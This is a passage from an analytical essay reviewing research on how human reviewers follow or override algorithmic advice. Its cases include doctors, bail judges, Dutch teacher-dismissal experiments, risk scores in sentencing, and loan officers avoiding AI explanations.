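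She could also count the same disagreement twice. The 63% figure already accounts for the possibility that the AI is useless. If she first lowers the chance that the AI is good to 34%, and then uses that figure to discount the same recommendation, she will wrongly conclude that high risk is about 70% likely. Her loss of trust should affect only how she treats the AI's later recommendations.

How much harm each kind of mistake does can reasonably affect what the reviewer decides. If missing a high-risk case does three times as much harm as a false alarm, she should treat a case as high risk whenever the chance is above 25%. But she should set that threshold by the harm to the people affected and apply it to all similar cases, regardless of her personal stake in the answer. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that bail judges seeking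 re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the election, with little change in defendants' misconduct.

The calculation also doesn't explain why a reviewer would become more confident after the AI contradicts her. If she thinks the AI is right more often than not, its disagreement should make her at least slightly less sure. However, becoming surer can be rational if she has other beliefs about how the AI goes wrong. For example, a recruiter who knows that a hiring tool rewards applications stuffed with keywords might treat a very high score as a warning. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) showed more generally that two people with opposing beliefs can see the same data, both become more confident and both be reasoning correctly, depending on how they think the data relate to the question.

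This defence has a limit. According to the philosopher Kevin Dorst's *Rational Polarization*, standard Bayesian assumptions imply that polarisation is irrational if people can predict it in advance, whatever their background beliefs. In the example, the reviewer has a 62% chance of ending up 90% sure and a 38% chance of ending up 63% sure, which averages to 80%, where she started. A reviewer who expects that consulting the AI will, on average, make him surer of his first impression is therefore breaking Bayes' rule. Dorst himself rejects the standard assumptions and argues that predictable polarisation can be rational, so not everyone accepts this test.

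### Doctors who knew how accurate the AI was

Researchers usually can't say how much a rational person would change their mind after getting advice, because nobody knows exactly how reliable the advice is. In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) avoided this problem by telling participants how accurate the advice was. They asked 372 Danish family doctors to read six descriptions of women with symptoms of a urinary tract infection. For each patient, the doctors estimated the probability of infection and said whether they would prescribe antibiotics. They then saw a test result, which was randomly positive or negative, and answered again.

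About half the doctors saw results from a dipstick, a urine test they use routinely. The rest saw results from a hypothetical AI tool that made predictions from the patient's medical records and dipstick result. The researchers gave both tests the same accuracy. Each detected 80% of infections and gave a correct negative result for 60% of uninfected patients.

A positive result is therefore twice as likely in an infected patient as in an uninfected one (80% compared with 40%). A negative result is three times as likely in an uninfected patient (60% compared with 20%), so it is stronger evidence. A doctor who starts with a 50% estimate that the patient is infected should raise it to 67% after a positive result and lower it to 25% after a negative one. Huang and colleagues estimated how much weight the doctors gave each result, where 1 is the weight Bayes' rule requires.

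| Weight given to the result | Dipstick | AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Positive result | 1.07 | 0.87 |
| Negative result | 1.12 | 0.55 |

The doctors followed Bayes' rule almost exactly when using the dipstick, but gave the AI too little weight, especially when its result was negative. On average, they changed their estimates 41% less in response to the AI. About a third of those who saw the AI's results largely ignored them, compared with 7% for the dipstick.

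The doctors knew the AI's error rates, so uncertainty about its quality is a weak excuse for ignoring it. They may not have believed the figures, and one wrote, "I don't trust AI yet." They could also reasonably have given its advice slightly less weight because it used medical records, and they had already read some of the patient's history in the case descriptions. But the descriptions were brief, so the overlap hardly justifies ignoring the tool. The doctors who ignored it also showed little sign of knowing better. In national records, their clinics used less technology than those of other doctors, but their antibiotic prescribing was similar.

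This is better evidence of algorithm aversion than of selective adherence, because the main comparison was between an AI and a dipstick, not between results that doctors welcomed and results they didn't. The low weight doctors gave to negative results is harder to classify. Among doctors who had planned to prescribe antibiotics, about 40% changed their minds after a negative dipstick, compared with about 25% after a negative AI result. Huang and colleagues think that doctors are trained to rule out infection when a dipstick is negative, but had no such rule for the AI and so treated its positive and negative results as equally informative.

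Alternatively, doctors may have resisted negative results from an unfamiliar tool because they were afraid of missing an infection. That would be closer to selective adherence. The researchers argue against this explanation because fear should have made doctors respond less to negative results than to positive ones, but they responded about equally to both. This argument is not decisive, because negative results were stronger evidence, and moderate fear could have reduced the response to them to the same level as the response to positive results.

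### Knowing something the AI does not

Reviewers can also justify an override with private information, meaning facts that they have and the AI lacks, even when the AI has an excellent record. Suppose half of all cases are high risk, and an AI known to be 90% accurate rates a case as low risk. The odds are 9 to 1 that the case is low risk. The reviewer then learns a fact that is 20 times as common in high-risk cases as in low-risk ones, regardless of the AI's rating. The odds become 20 to 9 in favour of high risk, a probability of about 69%, so she should override.

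However, the fact has to be new to the AI. If the AI has already taken it into account, the reviewer is counting the same evidence twice. In the second part of the Danish experiment, doctors saw an AI result and a dipstick result that always agreed. Some read that the AI had already used the dipstick result, and others read that it had not. Those who knew about the overlap had less evidence, so they should have changed their estimates by about 7 percentage points less than the others. The difference was only 0.2 points, with a confidence interval of about 3 points either way. When a positive dipstick appeared beside an AI result that already included it, prescribing roughly doubled from 8%, although that comparison covers only 130 decisions. A reviewer could make the same mistake when overriding an algorithm. For example, she might reject a recommendation to release someone because he has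 a criminal record, when the algorithm had already counted that record.

### Bail judges and the quality of their overrides

It is hard to measure whether private information improves real decisions, but *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) did so for 62 bail judges in a large American city. The judges decided which defendants to release before trial. By law, they were supposed to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or commit another crime. They saw an algorithm's risk scores and recommendation, along with details the algorithm did not use, such as the defendant's address and a full description of the charges. Across 37,855 cases, they overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain.

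A judge might override the algorithm just because she wants to release more people. To set such preferences aside, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 85% of defendants, they compared the misconduct rate among those defendants with the expected rate among the 85% whom the algorithm scored as safest. A judge who was more lenient than the algorithm but ranked defendants the same way would have the same misconduct rate in this comparison.

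For the comparison, the researchers had to estimate what detained defendants would have done if judges had released them. The court assigned judges to cases more or less at random within each shift, and some judges released nearly all defendants below a given risk score. Those judges' cases were therefore a good guide to how the whole group would behave. The researchers extrapolated from the pattern across judges to estimate the misconduct rate if everyone in the group had been released.

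Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better, and they report the same split in the journal version. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. They also estimate that 69% of judges would have done better by releasing the same number of people at random, but that figure is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 percentage points.

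The judges may have had other aims, such as preventing violent crime even if more defendants missed court. But the researchers found similar results when they counted only violent offences and when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others and used the information it had in similar ways. The two groups seem to have differed in how they used private information. The researchers built models that predicted each group's decisions from the algorithm's inputs. The better judges' actual decisions led to less misconduct than their predicted decisions, while the other judges' actual decisions led to more.

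Some of the private information the weaker judges used was a poor guide to risk. They were less likely than the better judges to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They were more willing to release people charged with violence against an adult, even though that charge did predict misconduct. They also reacted when an unrelated defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. Their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate barely changed. Across all the judges, the added caution brought no detectable reduction in misconduct.

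These results show that having private information is not enough to justify an override, because reviewers may use it badly. They don't show that the weaker judges adhered selectively, since someone who overrides inconsistently, or reacts to the latest shocking case, can make many bad decisions without favouring advice that suits them. The judges also had little opportunity to learn about defendants. They generally decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, and typically asked no questions. Reviewers who know more about their cases may do better.

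Angelova and colleagues surveyed 28 of the judges about what they considered when setting cash bail, and the answers suggest which information helped. The better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker ones gave more weight to demographic characteristics, mainly race. Court records also showed that, in response to an unrelated violent arrest, the release rate for the judges as a whole fell by 10 percentage points for non-white defendants but by a statistically insignificant 0.7 points for white defendants.

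## Stereotypes about the people being judged

The bail judges may have been acting on a stereotype when, after an unrelated violent arrest, they released far fewer non-white defendants but almost as many white ones as before. Reviewers often know little about a person beyond a name, an age and a few lines in a file, but these can be enough for them to associate the person with a group and form expectations on that basis. If reviewers accept harsh recommendations about a minority but question the same recommendations about everyone else, their decisions will be discriminatory even if the AI is unbiased.

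Stereotypes are a weaker justification for selectively following AI advice than most prior beliefs are. A police officer who doubts an AI's choice of escape route may know something about escape routes, but a surname does not indicate how well someone teaches. It is hard to call reviewers reasonable if they follow a low score more readily for one of two teachers with identical files because of her name.

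### Choosing which teacher to let go

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, used the same task in three Dutch experiments. Participants imagined sitting on the board of a secondary school that had hired three teachers for a trial period and could keep only two. Dutch school boards include parents and other local volunteers, so ordinary people could plausibly face such a decision. The idea came from the case of Sarah Wysocki, an American teacher who lost her job because of an algorithm's score despite a good record.

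For each teacher, participants saw a short written evaluation by a human-resources officer and a score from 1 to 10 predicting how well the teacher would perform. The evaluation was positive for one teacher, mixed for another and negative for the third. The three teachers scored 4, 6 and 8. Some participants read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores, and the rest read that human consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95% accurate.

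The two kinds of evidence always conflicted, because the teacher who scored 4 had a positive or mixed evaluation and another teacher had the negative one. Participants who let go of the teacher who scored 4 followed the score, and those who let go of the teacher with the negative evaluation overrode the score.

The first experiment, in February 2020, tested 605 participants for automation bias. All three teachers had typical Dutch names. Among participants given an algorithm's scores, 11.5% followed them, compared with 11.9% of those given the consultants' scores. Around 80% of each group let go the teacher with the worst written evaluation. Participants deferred no more to the algorithm than to the consultants. Because so few followed the scores, the later comparisons rest on the choices of a few dozen people.

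In the second experiment, a month later, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc changed the surname of the teacher who scored 4 to El Amrani for about half the participants. The name is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent, whom others in the Netherlands often stereotype negatively. The other two teachers kept their Dutch names. The researchers tested for selective adherence among the 792 participants of Dutch descent. These participants followed the low score in 12.3% of cases when it belonged to the Moroccan-Dutch teacher and 8.6% when it belonged to one with a Dutch name.

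The third experiment repeated the second with 1,345 civil servants in February 2021, and the pattern reversed. Among the 1,203 of Dutch descent, 5.0% followed the low score when it was for the Moroccan-Dutch teacher and 8.3% when it was for the Dutch teacher.

| Share who followed the low score | Dutch teacher | Moroccan-Dutch teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Public, algorithm's score | 10.6% | 11.6% |
| Public, consultants' score | 6.2% | 12.9% |
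| Public, both | 8.6% | 12.3% |
| Civil servants, algorithm's score | 5.9% | 2.7% |
| Civil servants, consultants' score | 10.7% | 7.1% |
| Civil servants, both | 8.3% | 5.0% |

### How strong the evidence is

The second experiment is the main evidence for selective adherence in the paper that named it, but it is weaker than its frequent citation might suggest. The odds of following the score were 1.5 times as high for the Moroccan-Dutch teacher, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.95 to 2.40. The result is statistically significant only on a one-sided test (p = .042), which checks only for an effect in the predicted direction. The ordinary two-sided test gives p = .083. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had registered their prediction in advance, which is the usual justification for a one-sided test. But the civil servants showed the opposite effect, so a result in that direction was clearly possible.

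Almost all of the effect came from participants who thought human consultants had produced the scores, which is a more serious problem for anyone interested in AI. In that group, 25 of 194 participants followed the low score for the Moroccan-Dutch teacher and 12 of 193 did so for the Dutch one. Among those who thought an algorithm had produced the scores, 22 of 189 and 23 of 216 did so, a gap of one percentage point. If the surname had made no difference, about 15 fewer participants would have let El Amrani go, only about two of them from the algorithm group.

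Alon-Barkat and Busuioc nonetheless conclude that selective adherence occurs with both kinds of advice. They reason that the surname had an effect overall, and that the difference between the algorithm group and the consultant group was not statistically significant (p = .147). However, a non-significant difference does not show that the two effects are equal, especially when so few people followed the score. Based on a rough calculation from the counts, the odds ratio for the algorithm group alone is 1.1, with a confidence interval from about 0.6 to 2.1. That is compatible with a substantial bias against the Moroccan-Dutch teacher, no bias, or a bias in her favour.

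The researchers had expected algorithms to make stereotyping worse, because a computer's score might make a prejudiced decision look objective and people might feel less responsible when a machine seems to be in charge. The results of the second experiment don't support this expectation. They point in the opposite direction, but are too imprecise to show that algorithms reduce stereotyping.

Even with a larger sample, the experiment could not separate selective use of the score from plain discrimination, because only the lowest-scored teacher's name ever changed. Without any scores, 4% of people might let go a well-reviewed teacher called Jansen, and 8% might let go the same teacher called El Amrani. If a low score then raised both figures by four and a half percentage points, the results would look much like those of the second experiment, even though people had given the score the same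 weight for both teachers. To show selective adherence, researchers would need to add a group that saw no scores and find that a low score raised El Amrani's chance of being let go by more than Jansen's.

Discrimination harms the person being judged whether or not people see an AI score. But if people discriminate just as much without a score, the AI's advice has not added to the problem, and a better AI or a warning about its errors would be unlikely to solve it.

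### The childcare benefits scandal

The survey of civil servants began a few weeks after the Dutch government resigned over a childcare benefits scandal. The tax authorities had used a self-learning algorithm to pick out benefit claims with a high risk of fraud, and nationality was one of its criteria. Employees then checked the flagged claims by hand, sometimes asking the family for more information. The authorities wrongly accused large numbers of families of fraud, many of them of Moroccan, Turkish or Dutch Antillean origin. Some had to repay tens of thousands of euros, and families went bankrupt or broke up. A parliamentary report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, came out in December 2020, and the government resigned in mid-January 2021.

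Alon-Barkat and Busuioc see the scandal as a textbook case of bias in an algorithm combined with bias among officials. The algorithm singled out families of foreign origin, and the officials, whose job was to catch its mistakes, tended to go along with it. The Dutch data protection authority ruled that both the automated selection and the officials' own investigations were discriminatory.

The scandal shows that human checks can fail to stop a discriminatory algorithm, but it is less clear that selective adherence was the reason. Officials would have done the same harm if they had accepted all of the algorithm's skewed flags without much thought (automation bias), or if they had been hostile to foreign families whatever it recommended. It would be evidence of selective adherence if officials cleared flagged families of Dutch origin more readily than equally suspicious families of foreign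 origin.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc consider three explanations for why the civil servants' results reversed. Civil servants' training might help them overcome prejudice, but other studies have found discrimination among highly educated officials. The civil servants might have wanted to look unprejudiced, particularly because the survey came through a panel linked to the government. The researchers find this plausible, but prefer a third explanation, that the scandal had made officials genuinely more alert to discrimination.

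Some evidence suggests that the scandal made the civil servants warier of algorithms. A third of them mentioned it when the survey asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. As a group, they were also less likely to follow the score when it came from an algorithm (4.8%) than when it came from consultants (8.6%). Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, the gap was smaller and not statistically significant (6.9% compared with 8.8%). Wariness of algorithms doesn't explain the effect of the surname, which also appeared when the scores came from consultants.

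The two experiments also differed in other ways. The civil servants were older, averaging 55, and mostly men. In their experiment, the teacher with the lowest score always had the best written evaluation, whereas in the earlier experiment she sometimes had a mixed one. Any of these differences might have affected the results, and the experiments cannot separate their effects from that of the scandal.

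With the two results combined, participants followed the low score in 7.8% of cases for the Moroccan-Dutch teacher and 8.4% for the Dutch one, practically no difference. The combined figures are misleading if the scandal temporarily suppressed a real bias, but if it did not, the first result may have been chance.

The civil servants weren't obviously more rational than the public, either. Someone who has just learned that an official algorithm discriminated against Moroccan-Dutch families has a reason to give less weight to a low score for a Moroccan-Dutch teacher. But someone who overrides the score for fear of looking prejudiced is also letting their own interests decide, which would be selective adherence in the opposite direction.

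### Risk scores for black and white defendants

Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, could better separate people's use of a score from their existing views because some participants saw no score. They recruited 554 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each participant read short profiles of 25 real American defendants and estimated how likely each defendant was to be arrested again or miss a court date if released before trial. All the defendants had been released, so the researchers knew the outcomes and paid participants more for accurate estimates.

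Some participants also saw a risk score from a statistical model. The model used the defendant's age, type of offence, earlier arrests, convictions and missed court dates. It did not use race, although the profiles mentioned it. Because both groups judged the same 500 defendants, Green and Chen could calculate how far the score moved people's estimates:

influence = (average estimate with the score − average estimate without it) ÷ (score − average estimate without it)

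For example, if people who don't see the score estimate a defendant's risk at 30%, the score is 50%, and people who see it estimate 40%, the score's influence is 0.5. An influence of 0 means people ignored the score, and 1 means they adopted it.

| Influence of the score | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Score higher than people's own estimate | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Score lower than people's own estimate | About 0.6 | About 0.6 |

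When the score was higher than people's own estimates, it had about 26% more influence on them if the defendant was black (p = .02), as one would expect if people found a high score more believable for a black defendant. The difference remained when Green and Chen accounted for the defendant's criminal record and type of offence. This result is better evidence of selective adherence than the teacher experiment, because plain discrimination would also have raised the estimates of people who saw no score, and the formula subtracts those estimates.

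However, the bias appeared only with high scores for black defendants. Low scores did not move people's estimates further for white defendants than for black ones, as they should have if people had found those scores more believable for white defendants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc describe Green and Chen's experiments as showing greater adherence both to high scores for black defendants and to low scores for white ones, but the influence figures in *Disparate Interactions* support only the claim about high scores.

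The effect was also small in practical terms. High scores raised the average estimate by 7.5 percentage points for black defendants and 6.3 points for white ones, and that difference alone was not quite statistically significant (p = .076). The unequal treatment could mean that participants trusted high scores too much for black defendants or, since the model was more accurate than they were, too little for white defendants.

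Green and Chen also measured how often participants departed from the score they saw in the same decisions. Participants rated the risk above the score in 30% of cases for black defendants and 22% for white defendants. They rated it below the score in 29% of cases for black defendants and 37% for white defendants. Race had no statistically significant effect once the researchers accounted for the defendants' other characteristics, including their criminal records, so the gaps alone are not direct evidence of racial bias.

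The more likely explanation is that participants double-counted criminal history. They raised their estimates for people with more arrests and convictions, although the model had already included those records. Black defendants had longer records on average, so the mistake hurt them more. A reviewer could do this without holding any racial stereotype, and would probably describe it as taking the defendant's history seriously.

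Participants who saw the score made better predictions than those who didn't, by about the same proportion for both races, but they still did worse than the model alone. Among defendants who caused no trouble, they wrongly predicted trouble for 18.3% of black defendants and 9.0% of white defendants. Their ratings of the model's fairness had no detectable relationship with the difference between its error rates for the two races, so they were badly placed to correct any unfairness in it.

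The participants were lay people with no power over the defendants. About 80% were white, and they learned each defendant's race from a line of text. Green and Chen point out that judges have more expertise but also see defendants' names and faces, which might strengthen stereotypes.

### What judges did with risk scores

A risk score could make judges less reliant on stereotypes. A judge who knows little about a defendant may use race as a rough guide to risk, and a score based on the defendant's own record might replace that guess. Similarly, when American policies stopped employers from asking about criminal records, employers discriminated more against black applicants, apparently because they used race to guess who had a record. But a judge who trusts the score more for some defendants than for others could just as easily widen the racial gap, so evidence from courts is needed to tell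 which effect occurs.

In 2011, Kentucky made risk assessments mandatory in pretrial release decisions. In a 2018 study, Megan Stevenson compared judges' decisions before and after the change. The assessment recommended immediate release without payment for 90% of defendants, but the share released this way rose only slightly, to 35%, and then fell back towards its old level. Judges evidently overrode many lenient recommendations.

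Later papers describe the findings differently, so it is less clear whether they did so selectively by race. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc write that judges were more likely to accept low scores for white defendants and override similar scores for black defendants. Green and Chen write that the assessments had no effect on racial disparities. Stevenson herself writes, in a later paper with Jennifer Doleac, that disparities grew, but largely because some regions took up the assessments more than others.

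Regional differences can look like selective adherence even when no judge treats defendants differently by race. Suppose one county has 900 white and 100 black low-risk defendants, and its judges follow 60% of recommendations to release for each race. Another has 100 white and 900 black low-risk defendants, and its judges follow 40% for each race. Across both counties, 58% of the white defendants and 42% of the black defendants are released. The remedy for this unequal outcome would be to get the second county to use the assessments as the first does; training individual judges about prejudice would not address the cause. Albright (2023) compared Kentucky defendants with identical scores and found that lenient recommendations widened the racial gap and that decision-makers varied in how far they followed them.

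In the early 2000s, Virginia began giving judges a risk score for people convicted of nonviolent felonies, with a recommendation, which judges could ignore, to keep the low-risk ones out of jail and prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared defendants just below and just above the cut-off for low risk, who should otherwise have been very similar. Those just below it were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, so the recommendation did affect judges. But fewer than half of the people it covered avoided jail.

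Stevenson and Doleac then compared defendants with the same risk score and the same sentence under the state's guidelines to see who benefited from judges' discretion. Among those whose scores were too high for the lenient recommendation, judges were about 3 percentage points less likely to spare black defendants jail than white defendants. That gap is substantial, since judges spared 16% of this group on average. Among low-risk defendants, race made no statistically significant difference.

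In both the Virginia study and *Disparate Interactions*, people relied more on a high score when the defendant was black, and there was no clear racial difference in how they treated low scores. The Virginia result is more important because the decisions were real, but its cause is harder to establish. Judges knew things about each case that the researchers did not, and prosecutors also influence sentences. The study also lacks a comparison with judges who saw the same defendants without a score, so some of the gap may be ordinary discrimination that the score failed to prevent.

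Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that racial inequality in sentencing changed across the state after judges began using the scores, although they could not rule out an increase of up to about 12% in black defendants' sentences relative to white defendants'. Inequality did grow in the courts where judges responded most to the lenient recommendations, partly because black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges sentenced them more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

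Following the algorithm every time would not have removed the gap. In the researchers' simulation, full compliance raised black defendants' chance of going to jail or prison by 3.7 percentage points relative to white defendants', though this result was not robust. Full compliance guarantees that people with the same score get the same treatment, but it doesn't remove differences in the scores, which may partly reflect how police and prosecutors have treated different groups.

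### When a pattern in overrides is deliberate

Virginia's judges departed from the scores much more for young people than for any racial group. Defendants under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to avoid jail than older defendants with the same score and guideline sentence. Judges were also more lenient towards women and unemployed people. An auditor who checked only whether overrides correlated with a personal characteristic would conclude that judges were biased in favour of the young.

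But judges in many places have long treated youth as a reason for mercy, because they think young people are less to blame for their actions. The score measured only the risk of reoffending, which is higher among young people. The judges may have accepted the prediction even when they overrode it. In the 2024 version of their paper, Stevenson and Doleac describe the deviations as "suggestive of alternative objectives". Green and Chen raise the opposite worry in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2020), that a risk score may lead officials to concentrate on risk and neglect the other aims they are supposed to weigh.

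A systematic pattern in overrides therefore isn't enough to show selective adherence. It also matters whether the reviewer could openly defend the reason for it. A judge can say that she spared a defendant because he was 19, and an appeal court or a legislature can disagree with her policy, but she could not defend sparing him because he was white.

Judges might still claim to know more about a defendant's risk than the score reflected. Stevenson and Doleac tested this by building a second prediction model from a wider set of information and checking whether judges tended to override the official score when the second model's prediction differed from it. They found no sign that judges did. Judges may have noticed things that neither model included, but the result makes it less likely that they overrode the score because they knew more about risk.

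Other research on sentencing suggests that stereotypes affect how judges use risk scores. Stevenson and Doleac cite an experiment by Skeem and colleagues in which practising judges sentenced hypothetical defendants. Seeing a risk assessment widened the gap between their treatment of poor and better-off defendants, possibly because it brought to mind negative stereotypes about poor people. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes a study by Ho in which AI recommendations led judges to treat men and women more equally. Judges also generally sentenced black and white defendants equally harshly based on risk scores alone, but they appeared to misapply the AI's recommendations when it came to race.

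### Whether human overseers correct a biased AI

In an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human overseers correct a discriminatory AI. Participants made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either an AI designed to be fair or a generic one that discriminated. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* that participants were equally likely to follow either AI, and that their oversight did not prevent discrimination by the generic one.

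This is bad news for human oversight, but it is not straightforward evidence of selective adherence. If most participants had shared the generic AI's prejudices and accepted advice accordingly, they should have followed it more often than the fair AI, but they did not. Some participants may have favoured men and others women, or they may have had different views about foreigners, so that selective adherence in opposite directions cancelled out in the average adherence rate.

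Gaudeul and colleagues ran a more direct test, because they also looked at participants' own preferences. Participants' choices reflected those preferences to about the same extent whether or not they had an AI's advice. The advice therefore does not seem to have given people licence to act on their prejudices, as Alon-Barkat and Busuioc feared it might, and it did not restrain them either. An earlier account by the Commission's EU Policy Lab (2024) said that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", which would explain why it made so little difference.

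Participants cannot have ignored the fair AI completely, because it reduced gender bias in their decisions, though not nationality bias. One explanation is that they accepted fair recommendations about women but resisted them about foreigners, which would be selective adherence. Another is that the fair AI's recommendations differed less from the generic AI's on nationality than on gender, so following them would have made less difference. Acceptance rates for each type of recommendation, broken down by the applicant's gender and nationality, would help distinguish these explanations.

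Reviewers may follow a biased AI because they defer to it, not because its advice suits them. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people screen résumés for 16 occupations alongside simulated AI systems that preferred applicants of particular races, and examined whether people's own biases affected the results. They concluded that biased recommendations limited people's agency. A deferential reviewer would discriminate against whichever group the AI disfavoured, including groups about which she had no negative stereotype. A selective reviewer would accept the AI's bias when it matched her own and resist it when it opposed her own. An experiment can distinguish deference from selective adherence only if the AI's bias sometimes contradicts the stereotype, for instance by favouring the minority applicants whom reviewers tend to mark down.

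## Reviewers with a stake in the answer

Reviewers at work often have a reason to want a particular answer, unlike the participants in most of the experiments described so far. A loan officer may earn a bonus when borrowers repay, and a judge may lose an election if someone she released commits a serious crime. A stake like this can make reviewers selective about AI advice, because they can use it to justify something they already wanted to do and to shift some of the blame if the decision turns out badly.

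An excuse can work even if nobody else will see the decision, because it changes how the reviewer feels about it. Reviewers have reason to shift blame only if someone else might blame them. The wish to avoid blame can also push them towards decisions they dislike. A judge who would prefer to release a defendant may still follow advice to detain him, because she would have no defence if she ignored it and he hurt someone.

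To show that a stake changes how people treat advice, researchers have to vary the stake while keeping the advice and the cases the same. In an experiment, they can do this by paying some participants differently. Nobody assigns stakes at random in courts and government agencies, so studies of real decisions more often find behaviour that a stake would explain but other factors would too.

### Moral wiggle room

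Economists studied excuses of this kind before AI advice was common. *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007) used a simple version of the dictator game, in which one person chooses how to split money with someone who has no say. Many people share the money, apparently out of concern for fairness. The researchers suspected that some share only because they cannot avoid seeing what a selfish choice does to the other person, so they let some participants leave the consequences of their choice uncertain. They called this freedom moral "wiggle room".

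Suppose option A pays you $6 and option B pays you $5. One option also pays another person $5, and the other pays them $1. You don't know which is which, but you can find out for free by clicking a button. If you care only about your own money, you have no use for the button and take A. If you care about fairness, you should click. But you might be someone who would choose B if you knew that A hurt the other person, and so would rather not know. You can then take the $6 without clicking and avoid thinking of yourself as selfish.

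Some participants chose to remain ignorant, and fair behaviour declined. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Larson and Capra (2009) confirmed the result with a double-blind experiment designed to rule out other explanations.

AI advice can give reviewers the same kind of freedom. A recommendation may come with an explanation they don't have to open, and it may suggest a profitable choice they would have been embarrassed to come up with themselves.

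### Advice that encourages lying

*Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people use AI advice as an excuse to lie for money. The researchers asked 1,817 people to roll a die in private and report the number. Each report was worth £0.50 per point, up to £3 for a six, but only one participant in ten, picked at random, was paid. Nobody could check an individual report, but honest reports from a large group average about 3.5, so the researchers could estimate how much each group lied.

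Most participants read a short piece of advice before reporting. Some advice encouraged honesty, and some encouraged reporting a high number. Other people had written half of the advice texts, and GPT-J, a language model the researchers had trained on those texts, had written the rest. The figures below are for participants who did not know whether their advice came from a person or an AI.

| Advice | Average report | Share reporting a six |
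|---|---|---|
| None | 3.98 | 20.7% |
| AI, for honesty | 4.00 | 21.9% |
| Human, for honesty | 3.92 | 19.3% |
| AI, for dishonesty | 4.59 | 32.4% |
| Human, for dishonesty | 4.58 | 38.9% |
| Expected if everyone is honest | 3.50 | 16.7% |

People lied somewhat even without advice. If everyone who rolled a six reported it, about 5% of the others must have falsely claimed one. Among people who read the AI's dishonest advice, the figure was about 19%. Telling people where the advice came from made no difference. Participants who knew that an AI had written their dishonest advice reported an average of 4.61.

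Participants had seen the die, and the advice contained no information about it, so they cannot be defended on the ground that a reviewer may reasonably distrust advice she disagrees with. Advice that encouraged lying could change only how they felt about a false report or what they thought other people would do.

People seemed to follow the AI's advice selectively, taking the advice that paid and ignoring the advice that would have cost them money, but the experiment shows the first more clearly than the second. Honest advice had less room to change what people reported. The AI's dishonest advice moved the average report about 30% of the way from 3.98 to the maximum of 6. If its honest advice had moved the average 30% of the way down to 3.5, reports would have fallen by only about 0.15 points. The confidence interval for the effect of honest advice runs from a fall of 0.28 points to a rise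 of 0.31, so the experiment could easily have missed a change of that size.

Leib and colleagues also asked participants to rate lying in the task on scales from 0 to 100. Among those who knew the source of their advice, people who had read dishonest advice considered lying more justifiable than those who had read honest advice (41 versus 28) and more common (76 versus 67). They did not assign much responsibility to the adviser. On a scale where 50 meant equal responsibility and 100 meant the adviser was fully responsible, the average answer was 28, about the same for AI and human advisers.

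People who considered lying more justifiable or more common also reported higher numbers, while how they divided responsibility had no detectable link with their reports. This suggests that participants used the advice as an excuse more than as something to blame, which makes sense when nobody can find out who lied. But participants answered these questions after reporting their number. Someone who has just lied for £2 has a reason to say lying was justifiable, so the lies may have influenced the ratings.

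The researchers varied the advice but not the stake, since every participant earned more by reporting a higher number. Money is the obvious reason to overstate a die roll, but some participants may just have followed the suggestion. A group with the same advice and a flat payment would have helped separate the two explanations.

### Loan officers who avoided explanations

The economist Alex Chan varied the reviewers' stake in *Preference for Explainable AI* (2026). Participants acted as loan officers for a private American lender and helped decide who would get real $10,000 loans. They considered two unemployed borrowers, one classified by an AI as low risk and the other as high risk. They could choose whether to see the AI's prediction and, in many versions of the experiment, whether to see an explanation of how the AI had reached it.

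Chan randomly assigned participants to one of two pay schemes. According to Altiorem's summary of the study, *Preference for explainable AI*, some received a fixed bonus of $0.50 and others received $1.00 only if the loan was repaid. The second group shared the lender's interest in repayment.

In the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, about 80% of participants looked at the AI's prediction, but only about 45% looked at its explanation. People whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely than the others to look at the prediction and less likely to look at the explanation, especially if they knew the explanation might involve race and gender. In a version that drew attention to checking the AI for fairness, they were about 10 percentage points more likely to skip the explanation.

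When the explanations showed that the AI penalised borrowers who were women or not white, participants were more likely to override its profit-maximising recommendation. Someone who wanted the bonus therefore had a reason not to open the explanation, because she could then follow the recommendation without knowing that she was discriminating.

The gap between the two groups almost vanished when Chan replaced the demographic information with arbitrary details, and it also shrank when he presented the explanations as purely financial. People paid for repayment had less need for explanations, since the prediction already showed which borrower was more likely to repay, but that doesn't fully explain the gap. If it did, they would have skipped explanations just as often when these had nothing to do with race or gender. This comparison makes the experiment much better evidence of a motive than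 the finding that people often ignore explanations.

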